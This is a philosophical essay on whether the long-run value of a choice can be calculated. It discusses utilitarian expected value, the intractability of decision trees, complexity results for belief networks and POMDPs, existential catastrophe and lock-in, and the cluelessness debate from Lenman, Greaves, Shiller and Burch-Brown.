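# Whether the long-run value of a choice can be calculated, and whether existential stakes make it easier

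## What would it take to evaluate every future branch of a choice?

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that an act is right if no other act available to the agent would produce a larger balance of good over bad. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed its classic form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For them, pleasure was the only good and pain the only bad, everyone's counted equally, and only the total mattered. Some later writers have replaced pleasure with satisfied preferences or longer lists of goods. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends on its consequences.

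Classic utilitarianism counts a pleasure in the year 3000 as much as an equal pleasure this afternoon, so the case for building a dam, or for buying a stranger a bus ticket, depends on everything that will ever follow from the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the obvious objection that utilitarians seem to require agents to calculate all the consequences of each act, for every person and for all time, which nobody can do. How far this objection is right depends on what the calculation would contain.

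### The sum over branches

A branch is one complete way the future could unfold after a choice, with all the later choices and chance events in it. Write a for an act, b for a branch, p(b|a) for the probability of that branch if the agent does a, and V(b) for the total value of everything in the branch. The expected value of the act is then

EV(a) = Σ_b p(b|a) × V(b)

In words: multiply the value of each branch by its probability, and add up the products over all the branches.

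*Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (Feldman 2006) applies the formula to a medical case from Frank Jackson. Dr. Jill can give her patient treatment A, B or C, or nothing. She knows that B will cure him with some unpleasant side effects (value +75) and that doing nothing will leave him worse off (−50). She also knows that one of A and C would cure him completely (+100) and the other would kill him (−100), but she can't tell which is which. The expected value of A is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and the same goes for C. B therefore has the highest expected value, even though Dr. Jill knows that either A or C would be better.

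Philosophers disagree about how to read p(b|a). Evidential decision theorists read it as an ordinary conditional probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains is the probability of a and b together divided by the probability of a. Causal decision theorists instead use the probability that the act would bring the branch about. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) illustrates the difference with a dictatorship that has taken over the world and secretly made itself permanent, which the public later discovers. The discovery is terrible news, so conditioning on it lowers the expected value of the future, but the discovery itself makes nothing worse. The causal reading is the natural one for a question about what a choice would change.

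To choose between two acts, an agent needs only the difference between their sums:

EV(a) − EV(a′) = Σ_b [p(b|a) − p(b|a′)] × V(b)

When comparing two acts, we can ignore any branch that is equally probable under both. We can also ignore any constant added to the value of every branch, because the probabilities under each act sum to one. If we add 1,000 to all of Dr. Jill's outcomes, B's expected value is still 75 higher than A's. So we don't need to know how good the past was or where the zero on the scale of value lies. This simplifies the comparison, but only for someone who can tell which branches are equally probable under both acts.

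The sum may not exist. If there are infinitely many branches, with large enough positive and negative values, the total can depend on the order of the terms. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports roughly this kind of distribution for the value of humanity's future, and proposes an extension of expected value theory to deal with it. The problem does not arise with finitely many branches of finite value, but the calculation is still hard.

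### A standard and a procedure

The actual value of an act is the value of the branch that comes about, which can differ sharply from the act's expected value. In an example from the *Consequentialism* entry, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the runaway. Some utilitarians hold that Alice acted wrongly but blamelessly, because only actual results determine rightness. Others hold that rightness depends on the likely or foreseeable results, so she did nothing wrong. The dispute matters less for an agent who has yet to choose, because she does not know which branch will come about and can only work with probabilities.

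Utilitarians usually reply to the complaint about calculation that their theory supplies a standard of rightness, not a procedure for making decisions. Bentham did not expect anyone to work through his calculus before every moral judgement, and Mill and Sidgwick made similar disclaimers. An investor whose only standard is total return may still do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone. Similarly, a utilitarian may do best by keeping promises and following ordinary moral rules, since people who try to calculate the consequences often get them wrong.

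I think few would deny that this answers the crude form of the complaint.

It also raises the same difficulty for judging which rules and habits have the best results. To claim that promise-keeping does better over the long run than some rival policy, one must compare two enormous sums. Utilitarians respond that a person can have strong reasons to think an act harmful without tracing its effects to the end of time. A parent who kills his children might happen to prevent a mass murder, but the children were at least as likely to grow up to cure a disease. This response relies on remote possibilities roughly balancing out, which critics dispute by raising the problem of cluelessness.

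Some utilitarians retreat from actual to expected value because they think an agent can work out expected value. Feldman replies that it is harder to work out, because the agent needs every possible outcome of each act, with its value and probability, and not just the outcome that would occur. He adds that if utilitarians settle for rough guesses at expected value, defenders of actual value can settle for rough guesses too. His first point seems right, but the second goes too far. If Dr. Jill guesses which treatment would have the best actual result, she will pick A or C and run an even chance of killing her patient, whereas a rough estimate of expected value will lead her to B. The two kinds of guesswork lead to different prescriptions, so expected value can still guide a person who has only approximations.

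### Three ways the task can be intractable

Feldman also describes what a full procedure would require. An agent would list the alternatives, then list every possible outcome of the first one, along with each outcome's value and probability. The agent would multiply each value by its probability, add the products, repeat this for every other alternative, and perform one of the acts with the highest sum.

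A real Dr. Jill would fail at the first step because she would have too many prescriptions to consider. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, which make about 288 million possible pairs, even ignoring doses. The outcomes would be harder still to evaluate, because Feldman defines an outcome as a total way the world might be, or a branch. In one that he imagines, the patient loses his aspirin, takes a different pill, has an upset stomach, wakes up feeling much better, and conceives a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Dr. Jill could not put a number on that world's value or its probability. Feldman remarks that her patient would be "dead and buried" before she finished the calculation, if she seriously attempted it.

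A comparison is tractable if an agent can carry it out with the computing power, evidence and time she has. She can run short of any one of these even if she has enough of the others.

Take computation. Suppose that a choice can be followed by ten possibilities, that each of those can be followed by ten more, and so on. Two steps give 100 branches, six steps give a million, and twenty steps give 10^20, or a hundred billion billion. A computer that evaluated a billion branches a second would need about 3,200 years to get through them, and a twenty-first step would multiply that by ten. Twenty steps is not many: at one step a day, they cover less than three weeks. (Feldman's own worry about arithmetic is milder. A thousand outcomes for each of a million alternatives makes a billion products, which an ordinary computer can handle in seconds. The growth of the tree is what defeats the machine.)

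The comparison can also be intractable because evidence is missing, even when the arithmetic is trivial. For example, a treaty signed this year either will or will not still affect anyone's life in a thousand years, so there are two branches and the sum has two terms. But there is no record of similar cases from which to estimate the probability, and a faster computer would not provide one.

Finally, calculation may not produce usable advice in the time available. A doctor with good data on three treatments can calculate if she has a free afternoon, but not if the patient will die in two minutes. Feldman accepts that calculation makes sense when the alternatives are few, the success rates are on file and nobody is in a hurry, but he thinks such cases are rare.

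Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book gave expected utility with subjective probabilities an axiomatic basis, knew these limits well. He compared his approach to the proverb "Look before you leap", but conceded that planning a picnic or playing a game of chess on that principle is "utterly beyond our power" (quoted by his son in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, 2020). The economist Binmore stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage meant his theory only for "small worlds", in which the agent can examine in advance every contingency that might arise. She cannot do this in a large world, and the whole future of civilisation is about as large as a world can get. In a large world, she looks harder at the events she thinks likely, and has to think again when something happens that she never examined. Sometimes she could not have examined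 it, and Binmore points out that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

### Existential catastrophe, singularity and lock-in

The proposal for making the comparison manageable concerns a small class of very large outcomes, and the terms for them need some care.

An event is an existential catastrophe if it prematurely ends intelligent life of earthly origin or permanently destroys most of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. This is essentially the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as Greaves reports it. The word "prematurely" is needed because extinction will come eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. The second half covers disasters that leave survivors, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of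 the world.

"Potential" is the slippery word. One might take it to mean the best future that is still possible, but Greaves has a counterexample. Imagine a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is as good as before, and yet this is plainly the sort of event the definition is meant to catch. She prefers to measure the loss in expected value. On her account, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

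EV(before) − EV(given C) > α × [EV(before) − EV(given X)]

where X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity and α is a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%. With made-up numbers, put extinction at 0, humanity's present prospects at 100, and a dictatorship that lasts at 5. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape is then worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The loss is about 94% of what extinction would destroy, so the takeover counts even on the stricter threshold.

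All this assumes that extinction would be very bad, which depends on V. The assumption follows naturally if one adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, as classical utilitarians do. Greaves notes that it is less secure if only effects on particular people matter, or if suffering matters far more than happiness.

A technological singularity is a rapid, transformative rise in machine intelligence beyond the human level. It could lead to extinction or to a civilisation much better than the present one. Greaves lists "friendly" advanced artificial intelligence among the possible events that would be as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

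Lock-in is entry into a state that a civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A near-permanent dictatorship would be both a lock-in and a catastrophe, but a civilisation could also lock in decent institutions. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that values and institutions could become locked in this century. A singularity-scale outcome is one so large and lasting that ordinary effects are negligible by comparison. It can have any cause, so extinction by a pandemic could qualify even if no machine were involved.

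### The proposal

Bostrom argues that outcomes of this size drastically simplify the choice. In a passage quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*, he estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years in colonising space, and concludes that utilitarians can replace "maximise expected value" with "Minimize existential risk!" (he has also proposed a more cautious rule of thumb, Maxipok). The simplification sorts all the branches into two groups: those in which civilisation survives and flourishes, with a value close to G, and those in which a catastrophe occurs, with a value close to C. If q(a) is the probability of flourishing given act a, then EV(a) − EV(a′) is approximately [q(a) − q(a′)] × (G − C). Since G − C is positive and the same for both acts, the better act is the one with the larger q, and nobody has to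 list 10^20 branches or say how large G is. With three or more groups, the agent would also need their relative values, but that is still only a handful of numbers. The approximation holds only if everything it leaves out is small compared with the whole product, not just with G − C. If an act shifts the probability of flourishing by one in a billion, the neglected effects must add up to much less than a billionth of G − C.

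## How hard is the calculation, even with full information?

A sum over many branches can still be easy. Twenty tosses of a fair coin have over a million possible outcomes, but we can find the chance of at least one head without listing them, by subtracting the chance of twenty tails from 1 to get 1 − 1/2^20. A similar shortcut might exist for the 10^20 branches of a twenty-step decision tree. Computational complexity theory studies when such shortcuts exist.

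To separate computation from evidence, suppose an agent already has a complete model of the world, with every probability and value filled in. Then only computing power and time can limit her calculation.

### Easy, hard and undecidable problems

Stenseke (2024) introduces the subject with a salad bar in *On the computational complexity of ethics*. If the taste of a salad depended only on how good each ingredient was by itself, a customer could walk along the bar once and take whatever he liked, and twice as many ingredients would take him twice as long. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may both be delicious and still be disgusting together. If any combination might taste better or worse than its ingredients suggest, he has to consider them all, and n ingredients make 2^n − 1 salads. With 30 ingredients, at one salad a second, he needs about 34 years. At a billion salads a second, he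 would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke mistakenly gives the last figure as 37 billion years.) Thinking a billion times faster would therefore let him consider only about 30 more ingredients in roughly the same time.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Most computer scientists call such problems "tractable". The class NP contains the problems for which a "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies the right hint. One example is whether some of the numbers on a list of positive and negative whole numbers add up to exactly zero. Nobody knows a fast way to find such numbers in every list, but if someone gives you a few that work, you can check them by adding. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast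 algorithm for everything in NP. Most specialists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, a claim written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

An undecidable problem is even harder, because no algorithm can answer every case of it correctly, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop, is undecidable.

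These labels apply to infinite families of questions, not to individual ones. A programmer can often tell by reading a particular program that it will stop, even though Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. This matters for ethics because an agent faces particular choices.

### Kinney's argument from belief networks

The philosopher David Kinney argued in 2022 that complexity theory poses a problem for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. He starts from two principles. The first is that if an event might occur, a large enough potential loss would oblige us to take costly steps to make it less likely or less harmful. The second is that no loss, however large, justifies such steps against an event that will not occur. For example, we should spend nothing on preventing Venus from hitting the Earth tomorrow, because it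 won't. So when the potential loss is large enough, whether we ought to act depends on whether the probability of the event is above zero.

Kinney represents an agent's theory of the world as a belief network, which is a set of statements with arrows running from some to others. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of truth and falsehood among the statements that point to it. Suppose that two independent statements point to "a pandemic kills a billion people": "a dangerous virus escapes", which has a probability of 0.1, and "a vaccine is ready", which has a probability of 0.5. If the virus escapes, the probability of the pandemic is 0.4 without a vaccine and 0.05 with one. If it doesn't escape, the probability is zero. The overall probability is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0225.

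Two arrows give four combinations, and forty give about a trillion. In a realistic network, many of the statements also depend on one another through causes further back. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that deciding whether a given statement in a belief network has a probability above zero is NP-hard. A network can encode a logic puzzle. A coin toss settles each of the puzzle's unknowns, and further statements check its constraints one after another. The last statement, "every constraint is met", has a positive probability exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for belief networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and solving logic puzzles is NP-hard in general.

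Kinney needs one more premise, because a longtermist cares only about statements that describe terrible events, and these might all sit in parts of the network where the calculation is easy. He replies that nobody can identify these statements from the network's structure and probabilities alone. If a spreadsheet showed how the statements depend on one another but replaced each statement with a number, you couldn't tell whether number 17 was a famine or a rainy day. Since any statement could describe a terrible event, the problem is just as hard when we restrict it to terrible events. So if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can determine, for every network and every terrible event, whether we ought to act. Kinney concludes that longtermism may not be able to guide action.

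Kinney anticipates the objection that, instead of focusing on probabilities of exactly zero, we could give some positive probability to everything we cannot rule out and ask which dangers are likely enough to justify precautions. Suppose that no catastrophe can be worse than losing a million units of value and that every precaution uses up at least one unit. Then a precaution can be worthwhile only if the probability of the catastrophe is above one in a million. Checking whether a probability exceeds a threshold of this kind is also NP-hard.

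An agent could also settle for an estimate. She can simulate the network many times, tossing the coins afresh on each run, and count how often the event occurs. Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that this gives good estimates quickly for any network, but that no equally general method exists once the agent wants probabilities in the light of what she has observed. (The simplest method discards every run that conflicts with her observations. If she has observed something improbable, it discards nearly all of them.)

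Precision also takes a lot of computing time, because the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the margin of error. Kinney calculates that a computer that takes one minute to get within 5 percentage points would take four minutes to get within 2.5 points and about 174 days to get within a hundredth of a point. At the same rate, an agent who wanted to detect a shift of one in a billion in the chance of survival would need nearly five billion years. In practice, she would try to calculate the shift directly from the few probabilities that her act changes, which means using a much simpler model.

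That is roughly what forecasters do. When Kinney published the argument, one reader objected that nobody makes predictions with a network too complicated to compute. Inference is fast in networks with few connections, and what matters is whether they predict well. Kinney accepts that one could draw a sparse network that includes a statement about an AI catastrophe, but he does not see how anyone could justify its probabilities when intelligent creatures interact in such complex ways. He is more comfortable with climate models, which are based on a lot of data.

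He may be right to distrust simple networks, but his objection is about evidence and would be just as strong if P = NP.

### Planning when the state is hidden

Kinney's agent only has to find a probability, but an agent who will make more decisions also has to plan, because the value of what she does now depends on what she does next.

The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. As Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define it, a POMDP has finite sets of states, actions and observations, an initial state, and three functions:

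- t(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- o(s), what the agent observes in state s
- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s

Several states can look the same, so the agent may know all three functions without knowing which state she is in. She is like a doctor who knows how a disease develops and what each drug does at each stage, but sees only the symptoms. In this model a branch is one sequence of states and actions, and its value V(b) is the sum of the rewards along the way.

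A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most flexible policies take account of everything the agent has observed so far. With only two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 2,046 possible observation histories. A policy picks one of the two actions for each history, so there are 2^2046 policies, a number with 616 digits.

No known method avoids the explosion in every case. Lusena and colleagues report that, for a finite number of steps, deciding whether any history-based policy has an expected total reward above zero is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. It includes everything in NP and probably much more.

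Lusena and colleagues proved that accepting a policy close to the best, instead of the best itself, does not help in general. A fast algorithm that always estimates the value of the best history-based policy to within a fixed percentage exists only if P = PSPACE. Even for the simplest policies, which react only to the current observation, a fast algorithm that always comes within a fixed percentage of the best exists only if P = NP. The same condition applies to a fast algorithm that always finds a simple policy at least as good as the average one.

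The proof for simple policies makes a large reward depend on solving a logic puzzle. Suppose a policy earns 4 if it solves the puzzle and 1 if it fails. If the puzzle has a solution, an algorithm that always achieves at least half of the best possible value must earn at least 2, which it can do only by solving the puzzle. So the algorithm would solve every puzzle that has a solution.

The problem becomes undecidable when the future has no last step. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They proved the same for whether a policy can reach a given total reward, with or without a discount on later rewards. Lusena and colleagues showed that when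 an agent observes nothing, no algorithm can always estimate the best possible long-run average reward to within a fixed percentage. Their proof builds a computer program into the planning problem. If the program halts, one plan scores close to 1, and otherwise every plan scores close to 0. An algorithm that could estimate the best score even crudely would therefore solve the halting problem.

The calculation can be hard even when the agent always sees the state. If she also has a list of all the states, she can find the best policy quickly with methods that go back to Richard Bellman in 1957. But nobody could list the states of a civilisation. We would have to describe it by facts that may or may not hold, and 300 such facts define about 2 × 10^90 states. Lusena and colleagues proved that with compact descriptions like this, even finding a policy within a fixed amount of the best is EXP-hard.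 Mathematicians have proved that EXP-hard problems lie outside P, so we know without relying on a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this one.

### From reaching a threshold to ranking two acts

A later critic of longtermism, who builds on Kinney, gives a short argument that ranking two acts is in general no easier than finding the value of either.

Take any planning problem M, a threshold r and a discount factor g between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward by g for each step of delay. Now build a larger problem in which the agent first chooses between two interventions. If she chooses Enter, she faces M from the next step on. If she chooses Safe, she receives r × (1 − g) at every step from the next one on, for ever. With r = 100 and g = 0.99, that is 1 unit per step. The values are

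Enter: g × V*(M)

Safe: g × [r(1 − g) + g·r(1 − g) + g²·r(1 − g) + …] = g × r

where V*(M) is the best expected total that any policy can achieve in M. Enter is therefore better exactly when V*(M) is greater than r. An algorithm that could rank any two interventions could also determine whether any planning problem has a value above any threshold, which Madani and colleagues proved impossible. So no algorithm can rank every pair of interventions.

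The argument is valid, but as long as there is a discount it is less alarming than it sounds. If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, everything after the first N steps is worth at most

g^N × Rmax / (1 − g)

For g = 0.99, the maximum total is 100 × Rmax, and stopping after 459 steps leaves out less than 1% of it. The agent can make the error as small as she likes by calculating further ahead. If one intervention is better than the other, however slightly, she will eventually find out which. Her calculation goes on forever only if the two are exactly equal, because then she can never rule out a difference too small to have shown up yet. But if they are almost equal in value, she can choose between them at random.

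### Cutting the future short

Utilitarians can't use this solution, because they usually refuse to discount value. At a discount rate of 1% a year, about 23,000 lives a thousand years from now would count the same as one life today. A constant risk of extinction would have the same mathematical effect as a discount, since people who never exist gain nothing from our acts. But this is true only if nobody can change the risk, and the proposal under discussion is to change it.

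Without a discount, the undecidability is not limited to ties. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) showed in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that approximation is also undecidable for undiscounted objectives. Their undecidability results cover any class of problems with an infinite or indefinite horizon in which the agent has only probabilistic information about the state.

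David Johnston objected to the critic's use of these theorems. Longtermists often imagine a short unstable period, perhaps the present one, followed by a stable state. If they are right, the agent only has to plan until the stable state begins, so the problem is finite. Whether this kind of lock-in is likely is an empirical question.

The critic replied that it depends on how the unstable period ends. With an asteroid that astronomers are already tracking, the date of impact is fixed and everyone will see whether the deflection worked. In other cases, our own choices determine which stable state we reach, and the process runs until we reach one. We then have to work out whether some policy leads to the good state with a high enough probability, which is the problem that Madani and colleagues proved undecidable. The critic added that expecting the unstable period to last ten years doesn't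 help, because that sets no limit on how long it can last, and that stopping the calculation at year ten and estimating the value of what comes afterwards doesn't help either, because the whole difficulty then lies in making that estimate.

This reply conflates uncertainty about which final state we reach with uncertainty about when we reach it. A finite calculation can handle uncertainty about which state we reach. If the process must end within N steps, the agent can assign the value G to the good final state and C to the bad one, and plan for N steps. Only uncertain timing makes the horizon indefinite, and a somewhat stronger assumption makes that manageable too. Suppose that the expected time until things settle is never more than ten years, whatever anyone does and however long the instability has already lasted. Then the chance that things are still unsettled after 20 years is at most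 1/2, since otherwise the expected time would exceed ten years. After 40 years it is at most 1/4, and after 140 years at most 1/128. If unsettled futures are worth something between C and G, a calculation that looks only 140 years ahead is off by less than 1% of G − C. Looking 600 years ahead brings the error below one billionth of G − C.

So Johnston's objection succeeds if the limit holds under every policy, but a policy that could keep the outcome unsettled indefinitely would defeat it. Johnston himself wondered whether the most valuable futures might be unstable.

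The critic also argues that we could not recognise the good state. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so the critic infers that we could not verify that a future run by advanced AI systems was safe. However, the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and an expected value calculation needs only a probability that the state is good, which an agent can assign without proof.

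Even where Johnston is right, a finite problem can be too hard to solve in practice. A computer could in principle solve it by trying every policy, but as we saw, the number of possible policies over ten steps can have 616 digits. The PSPACE result above also applies to finite horizons.

### Worst cases and actual cases

All of these theorems concern the worst case. An algorithm falls short if it is slow or inaccurate on even one family of problems, including one designed to defeat it. Lusena and colleagues note that existing methods are both fast and nearly optimal on many POMDPs, but have no guarantee of being so on all of them. *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, by Hsu, Lee and Rong, partly explains why some problems are easier. It measures difficulty by a covering number, roughly the number of small regions needed to cover all the beliefs an agent could come to hold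 about the hidden state. The paper proves that the agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a time that grows only as a fixed power of this number. If her observations keep her uncertainty within a few patterns, the problem is much easier than its size suggests.

The critic of longtermism wants more than methods that usually work. When a heuristic program scores act A higher than act B, we can conclude that A is better only if we know that the scores are close to the true values. Guaranteeing that they are close is, in general, NP-hard or worse.

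Even without a guarantee that an algorithm will work on every problem, one can sometimes check its result on a particular problem. Lusena and colleagues point out that, for some infinite-horizon problems, one can stop an exact algorithm once its policy is verifiably within a chosen distance of the best. Suppose such checks put the value of A between 60 and 70 and the value of B between 40 and 55. Then A is better in that model, even if the same program would fail on other models.

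The model that sorts futures into flourishing and catastrophe is about as easy to compute as any model, because the agent only has to compare two probabilities. But complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that anyone derived those probabilities from a detailed model of the world, since doing so may be computationally infeasible. The probabilities must come from something cruder, such as historical frequencies or expert judgement, and their quality depends on the evidence.

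### Does the argument count against every moral theory?

Kinney recommends that effective altruists return to helping people in danger now. He cites Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, where we can see both the danger and the remedy. But the difficulty of calculating with a belief network depends on its size and connections, not on when the events in it happen. A utilitarian who asks whether rescuing the child will have the best results overall needs to know about everything she and her descendants will do, so the question is no easier than one about extinction. The critic who constructed the ranking argument calls malaria nets a wonderful idea, but answered "I genuinely don't know" when Johnston asked what could justify a policy better than expected value does.

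Other moral theories face the same difficulty as utilitarianism. Stenseke examined problems from consequentialism, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and virtue ethics, and found that most of them are intractable. Consequentialists have to search through combinations of actions and infer causes from probabilities. Deontologists have to apply general rules and work out what follows from them, and virtue ethicists face the difficulty of learning. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion depends heavily on the word "perfect", since an algorithm that sometimes makes mistakes wouldn't count. Hardly any moral theory would survive if we rejected every one that nobody could follow perfectly.

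A donor who buys malaria nets makes her calculation easy by ignoring what happens in later centuries. She counts the children who will survive and the illness they will be spared, and there are good data on both. Her calculation ranks her options correctly only if the effects she ignores would not reverse the ranking.

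## Can unforeseeable effects be ignored?

A malaria net has effects its donor never considers. A child who survives grows up, delays people, makes friends and perhaps has children, all of which affects who will be alive in a hundred years. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that such effects make up nearly all of an act's consequences, and that nobody can predict them. If so, consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right.

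### How a small act changes who is born

Lenman imagines a bandit called Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard kills everyone except a pregnant woman called Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her too, Hitler would never have existed, so the deaths of Hitler's victims are among the consequences of sparing her.

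Like Angie, most people of her time who have any descendants in the twentieth century are ancestors of Hitler. Shiller points out in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that Hitler's family tree has about 2^100 places in her generation, or roughly 10^30. That is far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places each. Changes also multiply in later generations. If one different person in this generation means two different people in the next and four in the one after, there will be about a thousand different people after ten generations and about a million after twenty.

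Even a trivial act can change who is born. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them arrive everywhere slightly earlier or later than they otherwise would have. They delay other people by a few seconds, those people delay others, and some of those others were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does, and all its consequences, then depend on the decision to help.

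MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) give the rest of the argument. The foreseeable consequences of such acts are a "drop in the ocean" of their actual consequences. So if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly. Lenman applies this even to the Holocaust, which changed who came to exist afterwards so drastically that a consequentialist could not tell whether Hitler was wrong to start it. Since he was obviously wrong, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

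A consequentialist could try to count fewer effects as consequences. In everyday talk, we often treat a causal chain as broken when someone else makes a free choice, so perhaps the dictator's crimes are not consequences of sparing his ancestor. An objection in the notes is that this may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism, since our reasons to relieve a famine don't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it.

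Shiller challenges Lenman's story, which assumes for simplicity that each act leads to one definite future. If chance events are common, each act leaves open an enormous number of futures, and the range of futures may be much the same for two ordinary acts. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck makes no difference to which card you are likely to draw after a fair shuffle. Similarly, sparing Angie may have raised the chance that Hitler himself would exist without raising the chance that somebody like him would. Shiller concludes that the effects of routine acts soon dissipate. His argument requires the laws of nature to involve real chance, and he allows that they may not. If determinism is true, each act does lead to one definite future, and a different whim of Richard's would have led to a different twentieth century.

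### Cancelling in fact and in expectation

J. J. C. Smart compared remote effects to the furthest ripples on a pond, which soon become too small to matter. G. E. Moore had tentatively suggested something similar in 1903. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identities an act affects grows from one generation to the next. And the difference in value between what one child does in a lifetime and what another would have done is usually much larger than the value of helping someone across a road.

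The mathematics of random walks shows that we shouldn't expect these large effects to cancel out, even though some are good and some are bad. Suppose that an act has a million unforeseen effects, each independent of the others and equally likely to add or remove one unit of value. The average total is zero, but a typical total is about 1,000 units away from zero, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. Most of the effects do cancel, in the sense that 1,000 is a tiny share of a million. But if the act's foreseeable benefit is 10 units, the chance that the unforeseen effects total 10 units or less in either direction is below 1%. The probability that the act is better overall is about 50.4%.

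Greaves accepts the general conclusion that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than another. She denies that it should trouble us, because a utilitarian can choose by expected value. Let X be the size of a possible long-run difference between two acts, and let p be the probability that it favours the first act instead of the second. It contributes

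p × X − (1 − p) × X = (2p − 1) × X

to the difference in expected value. This is zero when p is 1/2, however large X may be. For the old lady, p should be 1/2. You can invent a story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. The same is true of every other remote effect of this kind, so only the foreseeable effects make a difference to the comparison. Nobody has to work out the full expected value of either act, which is the task that Feldman found so hopeless.

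This is a case of simple cluelessness, in which we are ignorant of the long-run effects but the evidence treats both options alike.

Lenman had anticipated this reply and objected that it depends on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that our evidence doesn't distinguish. This principle can lead to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you cannot see. The cover is either red or not red, which suggests a probability of 1/2 for red. But it is also either red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, which suggests 1/5. The same problem arises with measurements. If you know only that a square's sides are between 0 and 2 metres long, the principle suggests a probability of 1/2 that they are under 1 metre. But you also know that its area is between 0 and 4 square metres, which suggests a probability of 1/4 that the area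 is under 1 square metre, even though this is true exactly when the sides are under 1 metre.

Greaves answers that the contradictions refute only a fully general principle of indifference. Some restricted version must be true, since we rely on one when we give a coin an even chance of landing heads. Medical statisticians rely on one too, since they usually start from "flat" probabilities before they look at the data. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing a doctor about the chance that a positive test means disease. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction in general.

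Even so, the case of the old lady seems clear. The book and the square cause trouble because there are several reasonable ways to divide up the possibilities. A story about the old lady has just one mirror image, with the two acts swapped. Someone who gave the story a probability of 0.9 and its mirror image 0.1, while admitting to having no reason to favour either, would be making a mistake, because the difference would be arbitrary.

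Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less confident that anyone can defend the principle independently. She argues that practical reasoning requires it whatever moral theory we hold, so our inability to predict the long run does not count against consequentialism in particular.

### Averages over many acts

Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, replies to Lenman with a statistical argument. We may know very little about the consequences of a single act and still have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. She recommends strategies based on those patterns, where a strategy can be a rule, a character trait or simply the way a person goes about things.

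When many acts have independent unforeseen effects, those effects don't cancel out completely, but their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of acts. The foreseeable benefits grow in proportion to the number of acts, so they eventually become larger. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 10 and unforeseen effects that typically come to 1,000, either good or bad. Over 40,000 such acts, the foreseeable benefits add up to 400,000, while the unforeseen effects typically add up to only 200,000. One act has a 50.4% chance of doing more good than harm, but all 40,000 together have about a 98% chance.

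Burch-Brown notes that this sort of reasoning relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only to events that we can reasonably treat as if they had an underlying probability distribution. One proposal is that simple patterns emerge when the small influences on an outcome are numerous and independent enough, as they are with dice and the climate, but she says that the exact conditions are hard to specify. She also doubts Tyler Cowen's suggestion that only small acts are vulnerable to Lenman's argument, because larger acts may well have larger hidden consequences.

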